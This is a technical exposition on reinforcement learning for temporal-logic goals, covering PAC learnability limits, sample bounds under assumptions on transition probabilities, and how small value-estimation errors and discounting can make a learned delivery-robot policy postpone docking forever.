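A PAC guarantee means that after N samples, the learned policy's value is within ε of the best possible value with probability at least 1 − δ. The usual definition also requires N to be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards, which tolerate small errors in the estimated transition probabilities.

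For LTL, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that such algorithms exist only for formulas that can be decided in a fixed number of steps. Their central example, adapted here to the delivery robot, is a pair of mirror-image environments. Suppose the robot is in a hall with two lifts and can only call the left one or the right one. A call brings the lift with probability *p*; otherwise the robot stays in the hall. In the first building, the left lift goes to the dock, where the robot parks for good, and the right lift opens onto the stairwell. In the second building, the lifts are swapped. In either building, repeatedly calling the correct lift satisfies the robot's orders with probability one for any *p* > 0.

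A robot that has never seen a lift arrive knows nothing about which building it is in. N calls bring at least one lift with probability at most 1 − (1 − *p*)^N, and for any N there is a *p* that makes this as small as one likes. The number of calls needed follows in three steps:

1. As long as no lift has come, the robot's data have the same distribution in both buildings.
2. Any policy's success probabilities in the two buildings add up to one, because a run that ends at the dock in one building would have ended in the stairwell in the other. With ε below one half, a policy can therefore be near-optimal in at most one of them.
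3. So in at least one building, a learner that has seen no lift picks a near-optimal policy with probability at most one half. Its overall chance of failure there is at least ½(1 − *p*)^N. Keeping this below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

| p | Chance of seeing a lift in 1,000 calls | Calls needed for δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99996 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 0.63 | 2,302 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 2.3 million |
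| 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 2.3 billion |

Every row has the same number of states and actions and the same tolerances, so no formula for N that uses only those quantities can be right for all of them. Better exploration does not help, because the proof also covers learners that can sample any action in any state without first having to reach it.

The argument works for F dock, GF dock and G ¬stairwell because in these buildings the same runs satisfy all three, apart from runs of probability zero in which no lift ever comes. Yang and colleagues extended it to every other formula that cannot be decided in any fixed number of steps. The automaton for such a formula must contain a path from an accepting loop to a rejecting loop, or from a rejecting loop to an accepting one. They label the hall with the first loop and the places behind the two lifts with one accepting and one rejecting loop, so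 satisfying the formula again means picking the right lift. Alur and colleagues independently proved a weaker version, that no PAC algorithm works for safety requirements as a class.

The remaining formulas are called *finitary*. A formula is finitary if, for some number H, any two sequences that agree on their first H steps either both satisfy it or both violate it. "Dock within the first 200 steps" is finitary. "Dock at least once in every 200 steps" is a safety property but is not finitary, because the first violation may come at any time. Limiting it to the first million steps would make it finitary, but the robot could then stop docking after step one million. For finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues build the product with a finite automaton, give one unit of reward for acceptance and apply a known PAC algorithm. Their bound on the number of samples contains terms in H³ and H⁴, so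 it grows quickly as deadlines get longer.

### Existing algorithms on the same example

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the algorithms in use depend on *p* in this way. They combined each of five reward schemes, including those of Sadigh, Bozkurt, Hahn and their colleagues, with Q-learning and the related algorithms Double Q-learning and SARSA(λ). They ran all fifteen combinations on F h, "eventually reach the good state", in the two-action environment. They lowered *p* from 0.1 to 0.001 in five steps, allowed between 10 and 100,000 samples, and repeated each run until they had a precise estimate of the probability that the learned policy was within 0.1 of optimal.

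For each *p*, this probability rose from zero to one as the number of samples grew, but the algorithms needed more samples to reach 0.9 when *p* was smaller. A second environment, a grid in which the agent sometimes fails to move, gave similar results. So the algorithms eventually learned the right policy, but a user who doesn't know *p* can't tell how many samples that will take.

These schemes replace the formula with a reward, and Yang and colleagues conjectured that each reward is PAC-learnable once its parameters are fixed. Yang (2025) later proved in *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* that any computable and continuous objective is PAC-learnable. "Continuous" means roughly that two runs that agree for long enough have nearly the same value. Discounted sums are continuous. F dock is not, because two runs can agree for a million steps and still differ in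 value by one if only one of them ever docks.

A guarantee for the discounted reward can tell us nothing about whether the learned policy satisfies the formula. With γ = 0.99, *p* = 0.000001 and one unit of reward for reaching the dock, the expected return is about 0.0001 for always calling the correct lift and zero for always calling the wrong one. If ε is 0.01, both policies are near-optimal, and a learner can meet the guarantee without taking any samples. The original ζ scheme has the opposite problem. Reaching its extra state *t* is itself an undiscounted "eventually" requirement, so the two-building argument applies and the conjecture fails for this scheme.

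### What extra knowledge buys

The impossibility proof allows *p* to be arbitrarily small. If the user knows that *p* is at least 0.001, the robot can stop after 2,302 calls. If no lift has come by then, guessing by coin toss keeps the total risk of error below 5%.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gives a general method for "eventually" requirements that needs only a lower bound, p_min, on the nonzero transition probabilities. If an action can lead out of a set of states, it does so with probability at least p_min, so the chance of staying in the set through *n* tries is at most (1 − p_min)^n. For example, if p_min = 0.001 and a robot is still in the office after waiting there 4,603 times, we can conclude with 99% confidence that waiting never leads anywhere else.

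The method also computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the target from each state. Its cautious estimates of the transition probabilities leave some probability unassigned, which the lower bound counts as failure and the upper bound counts as success. The bounds get closer as samples accumulate. Earlier PAC methods would have needed longer than the age of the universe even for systems with a handful of states, while the method of Ashok and colleagues often gives reasonably precise results within minutes. It can run on a fixed time budget and report the ε it has reached, but as Yang and colleagues note, that ε may be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

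The smallest probability is a crude measure of difficulty, because a rare transition may not matter. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use a measure of how soon a run shows its long-run behaviour. The *ε-recurrence time* of a Markov chain is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some bottom component twice. For an MDP, it is the largest such T over all policies that assign one action to each state. A bound on p_min also gives a bound on T:

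T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|),

where |S| is the number of states. For the delivery robot on its original floor, where p_min is 0.09, the bound at ε = 0.05 is about 450,000 steps. The true figure is about 60, which is how long the policy that uses the narrow passage on every round takes to fall with 95% probability.

When T is known, a finite log can provide evidence about GF dock. Perez and colleagues describe a simple test for a fixed policy: run it for T steps, draw the graph of the transitions that occurred, find its bottom component, and check whether that component is accepting. With ε = 0.05, about 600 such runs estimate the probability of satisfying the formula to within 0.1, with 90% confidence. A log of 60 steps in the office is then evidence that the robot will never dock, whereas even a million steps would not be if T were unknown.

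The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until a count reaches a threshold *k*, it treats that action as if it led straight to success, so the best policy under its model tends to lead to actions with too little data. After each run of T steps, it updates the model and recomputes the best policy. It stops when that policy can no longer reach an action below the threshold within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's probability of success is within 6ε of the best possible, and the number of samples is polynomial in T, 1/ε and the numbers of states and actions.

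Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid where an agent has to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula sets *k* at about 71 million samples for each state and action, and the algorithm took about 40 minutes. Every policy it returned was optimal, although the theorem guaranteed only a probability within 0.3 of the best in nine runs out of ten. On a second example, an eight-state chain, a much smaller *k* was usually enough.

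Both p_min and T are properties of the environment that the programmer of a simulator may know, but the owner of a real building usually doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) replaces them with a limit ℓ that the user chooses. The limit applies to a policy's *expected conditional distance*, which is the average number of steps it takes to reach the target, counting runs that never reach it as zero. The paper's algorithm finds a policy that is near-optimal among those whose distance is at most ℓ. The number of samples grows with ℓ³ and 1/ε⁶, among other factors. Some dependence on ℓ is unavoidable, because the paper also proves that the number of wrong policies a learner outputs along the way can grow in proportion to the distance. Even a simple environment can have a very large distance. It is more than a million in a row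 of 21 states where each step forward succeeds with probability one half and otherwise sends the agent back to the start. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis) uses the same quantity for games with an opponent.

This guarantee makes no assumption about the environment, but it weakens the requirement. If ℓ is at least the distance of some optimal policy, the result is near-optimal without qualification. Otherwise, the limit acts as a deadline on average. Suppose the user of the robot with two lifts sets ℓ to 1,000 and *p* is 0.000001. Calling the correct lift for ever has a distance of a million steps, so the limit excludes it. The best policy within the limit gives up after about 45,000 calls and reaches the dock with probability below 0.05. A learner could therefore meet the guarantee by coming close to that policy, yet almost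 never dock.

### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram and colleagues start from the method of Ashok and colleagues, but they guess p_min instead of asking for it. Their algorithm for "eventually" requirements works in stages *k* = 1, 2, 3, … In stage *k*, it assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2^k, and it sets both the tolerance ε and the permitted chance of failure δ to 1/2^k as well. Each stage then does the following:

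1. It runs many simulations, mostly taking the actions that looked best in the previous stage and sometimes random ones, and counts the transitions.
2. It merges each end component into a single state, once the counts make an unseen exit unlikely under the current guess.
3. It computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the target and outputs a policy that assigns one action to each state.

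Early guesses may be wrong, and the policies from those stages have no guarantee. But 1/2^k eventually falls below the true p_min, and from that stage on each policy is within 1/2^k of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

The proof uses the gap between the best policies and the next best to get from near-optimal policies to optimal ones. The robot on its original floor has only twelve policies that assign one action to each state. If it just has to reach the dock once, the best of these succeed with probability 1, the next best with 0.9 and the rest with 0, so with a tolerance below 0.1, every near-optimal policy is optimal. As in the two-factor scheme, there is a smallest positive gap because there are finitely many policies. The argument would fail if random policies counted, because a policy that picks the narrow passage with a small enough probability can be arbitrarily close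 to optimal without being optimal.

The stages' failure probabilities, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on, have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma only finitely many stages fail, with probability one. After some finite stage, the algorithm therefore outputs only optimal policies. This is stronger than the limit guarantee of Le and colleagues, under which the policies' values converge to the optimal value but the policies may never be exactly optimal.

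On the original floor, the fourth stage is decisive because 1/16 is below both p_min = 0.09 and the gap of 0.1. If the passage is free nine times in ten and the robot falls there once in a billion attempts, p_min and the gap are both about a billionth, and the thirtieth stage is decisive. The algorithm never determines either number, so it can't indicate that it has passed the decisive stage. Palasamudram and colleagues do prove a lower bound on the gap, but it is only about 10⁻⁵⁸ for four states, three actions and probabilities in whole hundredths.

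The sample sizes in the proof are also impractically large. In stage 4, for a task that takes up to ten steps, the formula requires more than 10³⁰ samples of each relevant transition. Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical number of simulations "astronomically large" and use far fewer in their experiments, along with a shortcut for detecting when a run is stuck. The experiments therefore test a related algorithm that the theorem doesn't cover.

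That algorithm did well on nine standard verification benchmarks with between 7 and 27,766 states. The policies stopped improving at stage 2 in the median case and at stage 7 in the slowest. On the largest benchmark, the algorithm found a policy that succeeds with probability 1 after seeing 3.9% of the states. The number of samples ranged from 55 to 569 million. On two benchmarks, the measured success probability was 0.01 below the best possible, and on another the best possible was 0, so every policy was optimal. The algorithm also found good policies long before there was evidence that they were good. On the dining-philosophers benchmark, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds began to converge only around stage 16.

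The results so far concern reaching a target once. Palasamudram and colleagues argue that they extend to every LTL formula, since the learner can first find the states from which the formula can hold with probability one and then maximise the chance of reaching them. But finding those states requires a correct list of possible transitions, which the learner has only after it has observed every one. The alternative is the ζ construction, which turns GF dock into a single target, but the threshold for ζ is again unknown.

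### Mistakes that never stop

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) bounds regret, the total shortfall over training. Each episode adds the difference between the best possible probability of success and the current policy's probability. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. A regret bound covers mistakes made during training, which a guarantee that holds only in the limit does not.

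Palasamudram and colleagues point out that a regret-free learner may use infinitely many policies that are not optimal. For example, a learner could make the robot fall down the stairs in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 episodes the robot would have fallen 100 times, an average shortfall of 1%. That average would keep shrinking towards zero even though the robot would continue to fall for ever.

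### What each proof relies on

An exhaustive check avoids these difficulties because it doesn't matter how the policy was produced. But if the check's list of transitions comes from samples, the problem of the two lifts returns. A million trips through the narrow passage without a fall show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of falling on each trip is below about three in a million, but not that it is zero.

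| Guarantee | What it assumes | What the proof uses |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning becomes optimal for the reward in the limit | Finite environment, discount factor below one, shrinking step size | A separate entry for each state and action, and endless visits to each |
| Near-optimal after a known number of samples, for finitary formulas (Yang and colleagues) | A fixed horizon H | A finite list of states, and repeated samples of each action |
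| Near-optimal with high probability, for "eventually" (Ashok and colleagues) | A lower bound on the smallest transition probability | Separate counts for each state and action |
| Near-optimal after a known number of samples, for any LTL formula (Perez and colleagues) | The ε-recurrence time | At least *k* samples of each action that matters, and a known number of states |
| Near-optimal among policies that are fast enough, for "eventually" (Svoboda and colleagues) | A limit ℓ chosen by the user | Separate estimates for each state that the robot is likely to reach |
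| Only optimal policies after some finite stage, for "eventually" (Palasamudram and colleagues) | Finite environment, unlimited simulation | Separate counts, repeated visits, and a finite set of policies with a smallest gap |
| The finished policy meets the formula | Correct list of possible transitions | A complete list of states |

A neural network has shared weights instead of separate table entries, and a robot that steers by camera images may never see the same state twice, so the convergence proof and the counting arguments no longer apply as they stand. In a finite environment, a network that always takes its highest-valued action still follows one of finitely many policies, but this stops being true if the states are continuous or the network chooses actions at random. The impossibility theorem of Yang and colleagues still applies in full because it makes no assumption about how the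 learner stores what it has learned.

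## How small value errors can postpone the goal for ever

In the limit, tabular Q-learning learns every value exactly. A neural network only approximates the values, which is enough for many purposes. But when the policy must eventually reach a goal, an error of half a percent in two values can reduce the probability of success from one to zero.

### Waiting one more step

Suppose the main corridor is always free. From the hall, the robot can *go*, which takes it to the dock in one step, or *wait*, which leaves it in the hall. The robot receives one unit of reward when it reaches the dock, and the run ends. Going therefore has a value of 1, while waiting once and then going has a value of γ, because the reward comes one step later. The *action gap* is the difference in value between the best action and the next best, here 1 − γ.

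A *greedy* policy takes whichever action has the highest estimated value. With γ = 0.99, the true values are 1 for going and 0.99 for waiting. Suppose a network estimates 0.9949 for going and 0.9951 for waiting, so each estimate is off by 0.0051. The greedy policy waits, which leaves the robot in the same state with the same two estimates, so it waits again. The robot never docks, and F dock has probability zero. This can happen whenever the network underestimates going and overestimates waiting, each by more than half the action gap (0.005 here). GF dock fails if every route to the dock contains one such state, even if the network picks the right action everywhere else.

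Even when the gap is small, a network that wrongly chooses to wait will repeat the mistake, because waiting leads back to the same decision. Small gaps are usually thought to be harmless, which is correct for a single decision, since one wait loses only 0.01. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) argues that the learner need not worry when the gap is very small relative to the noise, because the wrong action is nearly as good as the right one. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) likewise notes that a small gap makes confusion more likely but keeps the regret from a wrong choice small.

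Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, trace the problem to the definition of optimal values, which assumes that the agent takes a second-best action once and acts optimally afterwards. So 0.99 is the correct value of waiting once, but a policy that always waits is worth 0, which is not among the optimal values. In their example, an agent can keep eating cake, each time with an even chance of ending up in a bad state permanently. An error the size of the action gap can make it choose the worst policy, which is to eat whenever it can. That policy loses less than twice the gap because the agent soon leaves the state where it makes the mistake, whereas the waiting robot never leaves and loses 100 times the gap.

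### The bound on a greedy policy's loss

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, gave the standard guarantee for this situation. If every estimated action value is within ε of the true optimal value, the greedy policy's value in any state is below the optimum by at most

2ε / (1 − γ).

The estimate for the best action can be ε too low and the estimate for the chosen action ε too high, so one choice costs at most 2ε. The policy may make a mistake of that size at every step, and 2ε + γ2ε + γ²2ε + … adds up to the bound. (If the learner stores values of states instead of actions and knows the transition probabilities, the bound is 2γε/(1 − γ).)

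The waiting robot reaches this bound exactly. With ε = 0.005, both estimates can be 0.995, and the theorem holds however the tie is broken. A policy that breaks it in favour of waiting has value 0 instead of 1, so its loss is 1, which equals 2 × 0.005 / 0.01. Since returns in this task lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 1 rules nothing out.

Even a bound on value loss well below 1 may not guarantee that the agent reaches the goal. Singh and Yee warn that a small loss of discounted reward does not necessarily mean that the agent nearly succeeded, since a policy that never reaches the goal may have almost the same value as one that does. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for reaching its dock, a robot 1,000 steps away loses only about 0.00004 by never setting out.

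The user also cannot calculate ε, because it depends on the unknown optimal values. Singh and Yee instead use δ, the largest change that one more exact update would make to any estimate. Since ε is at most δ/(1 − γ), the loss in value is at most 2δ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, this bound is below 1 only if the change is below 0.00005 in every state. A low training loss does not guarantee this, because it is an average over the states in the network's data.

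### Distance and the discount factor

In a corridor with the dock *d* steps away, stepping forward is worth γ^(d−1) and waiting is worth γ^d, so the action gap is

(1 − γ) γ^(d−1).

| Steps to the dock | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.0037 | 0.0009 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.0000004 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 |

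At a distance of d steps from the dock, the gap is largest when γ = 1 − 1/d, where it is about 0.37/d. At 100 steps, no discount factor can make a step forward worth more than about 0.0037, so value errors above 0.0018 can stop the robot there.

This changes little when outcomes are random. Wherever the robot can wait without reward, waiting one step lowers the expected return by 1 − γ times the value of the state. If the dock is at most H steps away on average, that value is at least γ^(H−1). Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound of the same form, (1 − γ)γ^(H−1), on how much the value rises on average with each step towards the goal, and use it to turn value functions into proofs in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*.

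The reward schemes for LTL are faithful to the formula only if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, but raising γ shrinks the gap near the dock in proportion to 1 − γ. With the γ = 0.99999 that Bozkurt and colleagues used outside accepting states, one wait in the hall lowers the value by about 0.00001. In the building where the robot falls in the narrow passage once in a billion attempts, γ had to differ from 1 by no more than about a billionth for the main corridor to rank first. One wait then lowers the value by about a billionth, which is too small a difference for 32-bit floating-point numbers, a common format for network outputs, to represent near 1.

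### When waiting and going tie

Some methods remove the conflict with the formula by setting γ = 1 outside accepting states, a scheme that *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) calls *eventual discounting*. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) uses the same scheme, and *DeepLTL* (2024) extends it to training on many formulas at once.

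But in the hall, waiting and going then have exactly the same value, as waiting and leaving do in the office under the ζ scheme. So even a learner with exact value estimates needs a tie-breaking rule that picks the action that makes progress.

Choosing at random among tied actions, as Hahn and colleagues' program does, is such a rule when the values are exact. A network's outputs are rarely exactly equal, so the rule would almost never apply, and the greedy policy would take whichever action has the highest value because of the error. The user could treat values as tied when they differ by less than some tolerance. But in the building with the one-in-a-billion fall, taking the narrow passage once is worth only a billionth less than taking the main corridor. With any practical tolerance, those two actions would also count as tied, and a robot that picks between them at random for ever will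 eventually fall.

The learner may also settle on wrong values, because with γ = 1 the equation for the hall is

V(hall) = max { V(dock), V(hall) },

and every V(hall) that is at least V(dock) solves it. Xuan and colleagues give an example in which a state that loops back to itself without reward can take any value at all. If the learner happens to settle on 2, the loop looks better than an accepting state worth 1. They prove that, for a fixed policy, the solution is unique once the values in all rejecting bottom components are set to zero. That is difficult to impose during learning, because the components change with the policy. The hall is a rejecting bottom component only if the robot waits there.

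In some models, no strategy is optimal. *Greatest Fixed Points of Probabilistic Min/Max Polynomial Equations* (2015) describes a process whose members multiply, in which each further delay raises the chance of success towards one half but endless delay reduces it to zero. By contrast, *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states that a finite MDP always has a policy that reaches the goal with the highest possible probability, so the only difficulty is deriving such a policy from the values.

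### Errors that more data may not remove

A value table also has errors, but they come from chance outcomes and average out. If the sampled returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes about 10,000 independent samples to bring the standard error of one entry down to 0.005. At γ = 0.999, where half the gap is 0.0005, it takes a million. With enough visits, though, the greedy policy goes to the goal.

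More visits to the hall may not correct a network in the same way, because the weights that determine the hall's values also have to fit other states. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, expect a learner with limited memory, such as a neural network, to keep some minimum error, while one that stores every example can bring its error towards zero.

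van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of shared parameters in a chain of 50 states where moving left is always best. They compared a table with approximators that share parameters among two, three or five neighbouring states. All of them could represent the true values exactly, and all received updates for every state and action in turn, so neither exploration nor lack of capacity could explain a failure. After 100,000 sweeps the table worked at every discount factor. The others failed below some threshold, which was higher the more widely they shared parameters.

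Van Seijen and colleagues attribute this to how much the gaps vary across states. At a low discount factor, the gaps are large near the goal and tiny far from it, so a shared parameter that is slightly wrong for nearby states could easily reverse the ranking of actions in distant ones. Small gaps alone did not explain this, since multiplying all rewards by 100 made the gaps 100 times larger but changed the results very little.

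In deep networks, the ranking of actions by estimated value also keeps changing. Training on one batch of states alters the outputs for other states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) analyses this effect as *churn*. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured it in agents that play Atari games and found that a single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of states. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, an update still changed it in about 5% of states for one of the agents. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

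During training, churn can get a waiting robot moving again, since a later update may switch its action in the hall back to "go". Schaul and colleagues found that in many games the agent needed no deliberate random exploration as long as it acted with the constantly changing network. Without that exploration, performance often collapsed when the agent acted with a copy refreshed only every 120,000 frames. Once a network is frozen for deployment, its action in the hall stays whatever it was after the last update. Success during training could therefore overstate how often the finished policy reaches the dock.

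### Why taking a maximum favours waiting

Q-learning's own update rule can push the errors in the harmful direction. The target for "go" is simply the reward, 1. The target for "wait" is γ times the *highest* estimate in the hall, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high even if each is right on average. Thrun and Schwartz calculated the excess for *n* actions with the same true value and independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. On average, the maximum is too high by

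c = ε (n − 1)/(n + 1),

which is ε/3 for two actions and 2ε/3 for five. The excess is smaller when the values differ, and it vanishes when the errors are too small to change which action looks best.

If the excess is *c* at every update, the value of waiting moves towards γ(1 + c). This exceeds 1, the value of going, when γ > 1/(1 + c), the condition under which Thrun and Schwartz expect Q-learning to fail. At γ = 0.99, an excess just above 0.0101 is enough.

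The overestimate can then grow with each update. Suppose the robot has three ways of idling (standing still, beeping and flashing a light), and every update adds fresh errors of up to 0.03. Because the three are equally good, the maximum of their estimated values is on average about 0.015 too high. The value of idling climbs until Q = 0.99(Q + 0.015), which gives Q ≈ 1.49, although no run can earn more than 1. Thrun and Schwartz saw the same effect on a larger scale in one of their less successful networks, whose values were often 10 or more above their targets in a task where the final reward was 1.

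Thrun and Schwartz calculated that for a 60-step path with five available actions, the error in the value estimates must stay below 0.0094, even with the best possible discount factor. With errors of 0.025, they expected no discount factor to work for paths of 24 steps or more. These are worst-case estimates for deterministic environments, but they fitted the results of an experiment reasonably well. In it, a simulated robot with five actions had to get around an obstacle to reach a goal. Even with the best of the six function approximators tested, learning failed completely when the discount factor γ was 0.98, the highest value tested.

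Recent work confirms the cause. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) added zero-mean noise to the values used in updates. Q-learning's value estimates settled above the true optimum, while SARSA, which averages over the policy's own actions instead of taking a maximum, was barely affected. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate upper bounds for errors above and below the true values. The bound for errors above shrinks more slowly, but individual runs may not show this difference because these are only upper bounds.

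The standard correction, Double Q-learning, picks the best action with one set of values and evaluates it with another. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that Double DQN, the version most used with networks, removes only part of the bias. Even if all the bias were removed, ordinary errors could still exceed 0.005.

### Larger gaps

The most direct remedy is to change the update so that second-best actions get lower values. Bellemare and colleagues propose a *consistent* update, which values an action that leaves the agent in the same state as if the agent will repeat it. For the robot in the hall this gives Q(wait) = γQ(wait), so waiting is worth 0 and the action gap grows from 0.01 to 1. However, the update only lowers the value of actions that leave the state unchanged. It does not lower the value of pacing between the hall and the office for ever, because the robot is never in the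 same state twice in a row.

*Advantage learning* does not need such loops. At each update it subtracts a fraction α of the current gap from an action's value, and in the hall the gap becomes (1 − γ)/(1 − α). With α = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9, so the robot can tolerate errors of almost 0.05. Bellemare and colleagues prove that such updates still lead to an optimal policy if the learner represents the values exactly, which a network doesn't do. Advantage learning did significantly better than ordinary updates on 37 of 60 Atari games and worse on one. Schaul and colleagues found that it also reduces churn.

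This failure occurred in a simulation where an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal one kilometre away, which took 50,000 steps or more. The agent's value estimates were interpolated from a coarse grid. Ordinary updates at first produced policies that circled the goal for ever, while an extended form of the consistent update soon produced policies that reached it.

Larger action gaps can slow learning. On a small chain in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022), advantage learning raised the mean gap from 1.65 to 163.33 but needed 138 iterations instead of 78 to reach the optimal values, because it reinforced early wrong choices. Larger gaps also don't help if the network's errors grow with them, as seems to have happened when van Seijen and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 100.

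Van Seijen and colleagues address this by learning the logarithm of the value. The logarithm of γ^(d−1) falls by −ln γ with each step of distance, up to a cutoff that the user sets. At γ = 0.5 the gap is therefore 0.69, whether the dock is one step away or fifty. This makes low discount factors usable, but low discount factors also make the reward a less faithful stand-in for the formula. At γ = 0.5, the policy that maximises the discounted reward takes the narrow passage.

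### Paying for progress

Another option is to reward the robot for getting closer to the dock, but a poorly designed bonus creates a new way to postpone docking. If each step closer earns 0.03 and a step back carries no penalty, a robot one step from the dock can pace back and forth for ever and earn a discounted reward of about 1.5 at γ = 0.99, compared with 1.03 for docking.

A safer bonus is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a score that rises towards the dock. The robot loses by retreating whatever it gained by approaching, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The bonus can speed up learning, and if Φ is close to the true value, the network has less to fit. But it lowers the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action gap stays at 1 − γ and waiting loses no more value than before.

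Thrun and Schwartz suggest a fixed penalty per step instead of discounting, which keeps the gap the same at every distance. The designer then has to choose a penalty for falling. In the building with the one-in-a-billion fall, the narrow passage saves about 0.9 steps per trip compared with the main corridor. If a fall ends the run, its penalty has to exceed the total penalty for about 800 million steps, or the robot will use the passage. The step penalties meant to keep the robot moving are then tiny relative to the range of values the network has to represent.

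### Deadlines

A deadline replaces "eventually dock" with "dock within *k* steps". No discounting is needed, and waiting reduces the probability of docking by more as time runs out. If the main corridor is always free, waiting has no effect on that probability until the last step, when it lowers it from 1 to 0. The action gap is then 1, so value errors below 0.5 do no harm.

If the corridor is the only way to the dock and is free half the time, waiting one step with *k* steps left lowers the probability of docking in time by 0.5^k. A robot whose value estimates are off by up to 0.005 may idle as long as that loss is below 0.01, but with six steps left it has to start trying, and it still docks in time with probability 0.98. Under the discounted reward, the same errors could have kept it from ever docking.

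Setting a deadline changes the requirement and makes the problem larger. As van Seijen and colleagues note, the best policy for a fixed horizon generally depends on the time step, so the network needs a clock as an extra input, and a deadline of 200 steps turns four places into as many as 800 states. A deadline can also encourage risk. On the robot's original floor, the narrow passage reaches the dock in one step with probability 0.81 and the main corridor with probability 0.5, so a robot that has idled until its last step should take the passage. If the robot has to dock at least once in every 200 steps for ever, it will fail with probability one, because the corridor will eventually be blocked 200 times in a row, whereas GF dock, which sets no deadline, holds with probability one in the same building.

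*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) builds a soft deadline into the logic through discounting, so that a formula counts for less the later it comes true. This makes a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee possible for a learner. But an optimal policy may need more memory as the discount factor grows, and with several discount factors it can need infinite memory.

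### The procrastination paradox

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a similar failure in agents that reason by proof. Each agent in an endless series can press a button or leave it to the next, and the goal is for one of them to press it eventually. Every agent can prove that its successor will ensure this, so it sees no need to press the button itself, and nobody ever does.

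*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, attributes the paradox to giving each agent a separate logical system that treats the next agent's system as sound. A commenter instead attributes it to reasoning that has steps but no base case, and says the button would get pressed if the relation between agents and their successors were well-founded. Alpern and Schneider's liveness proofs rest on the same condition. The post also restates the paradox with reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs which can themselves consult the oracle. Such an oracle can consistently give probability one to the button being pressed eventually even though no agent presses it. The value equation for the hall has the same form when γ = 1, so waiting can have the same value as docking on the assumption that the robot will dock later, even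 if it never does.

Yudkowsky's agents go wrong for a different reason than the robot does. They make no numerical errors, but they trust their successors' reasoning. The robot does not reason about its later self. Its values are calculated on the assumption that its next move will be the best one, and an error in those values makes the assumption false. The post mentions a possible solution, which is to let late actions have only a small effect on utility, as discounting does. If the robot's values are exact, any γ below one breaks the tie. If a network estimates the values, its errors must also be smaller than half the value lost by waiting one step.

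## Why training may not settle on the right values

Whether a network's errors ever become that small depends on how it learns. The proof that errors shrink to zero in tabular Q-learning assumes discounting in every state and a separate table entry for each state-action pair. Liveness rewards weaken or remove the discounting, and a network does not store values in separate entries.

### How a table loses its errors

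Suppose every entry in the table is within *e* of its true value, and the learner replaces each entry with the expected value of r + γ max_b Q(s′, b). The reward doesn't depend on the estimates, and the largest estimate for s′ is within *e* of the largest true value, so the new entry is within γe of its true value. One *sweep*, which updates every entry once, therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Such an update is a *contraction*, so only one set of values can satisfy the equations, and repeated sweeps approach it from any starting point.

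In Q-learning, the sampling noise averages out, and the contraction removes the rest of the error.

After *k* sweeps, at most γ^k of the original error remains, so the guarantee weakens as γ approaches one:

| γ | Sweeps that guarantee a hundredfold cut in the error |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 460 |
| 0.9999 | 46,000 |
| 0.99999 | 460,000 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ | 46 billion |

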